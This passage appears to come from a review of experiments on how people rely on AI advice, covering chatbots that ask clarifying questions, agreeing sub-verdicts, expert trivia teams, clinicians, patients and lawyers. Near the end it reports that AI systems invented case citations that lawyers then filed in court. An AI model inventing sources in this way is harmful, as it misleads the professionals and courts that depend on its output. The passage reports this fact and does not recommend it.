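People who answered questions were also more satisfied. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because the replies they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group's replies used preferences picked at random. But matching preferences can't explain all of it, since a two-week wait misses the deadline whichever lock someone prefers. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty reply when the mistake was in a part the chatbot had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have taken the question as a sign that the chatbot had handled that part correctly.

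People can be similarly reassured when two assessments agree. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed some people separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. People accepted the overall advice more often when these verdicts agreed, although the researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Across all cars, showing the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. Agreement is often informative in practice, so people had some reason to rely on it, but designers should check that it predicts accuracy before displaying it.

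### Short online tasks and professional work

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and used people with little expertise or personal stake in the answers. In several, the AI was wrong 25% to 50% of the time, an error rate that gives researchers enough errors to study but is too high for many real uses. When errors are rarer, accepting more advice helps more, though people may become less alert to the errors that remain. Participants often received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

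The trivia tournaments were more realistic in some of these respects. The players were experts who wanted to win, and they worked with two AI systems over several rounds. Teams got better at picking the right answer when the systems disagreed, going from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have been right 77.6% of the time. But the experts still showed confirmation bias. When one system repeated a team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time.

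The evidence on clinicians is more limited. Fok and Weld's survey includes a study of sepsis treatment in which feature attributions did not help people and AI together do better than either alone. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which clinicians accepted an AI system's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves. That fits the argument about checking, but it does not show that clinicians catch more errors when they have such evidence.

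Patients may have even more difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do. They did worse than the models alone and no better than people who used their usual resources. The models' knowledge was evidently not enough, because people also had to describe their symptoms and interpret the advice.

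Professionals don't always check AI output either, even when they are responsible for it. Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with citations that AI had invented, although looking up a case is usually much quicker than researching one. We can't tell from these incidents how often lawyers check, because only the failures make the news. A lender could measure how often its own loan officers check by adding known errors, such as a misread income, to some practice files and counting how often the officers accept right and wrong recommendations with and without explanations.
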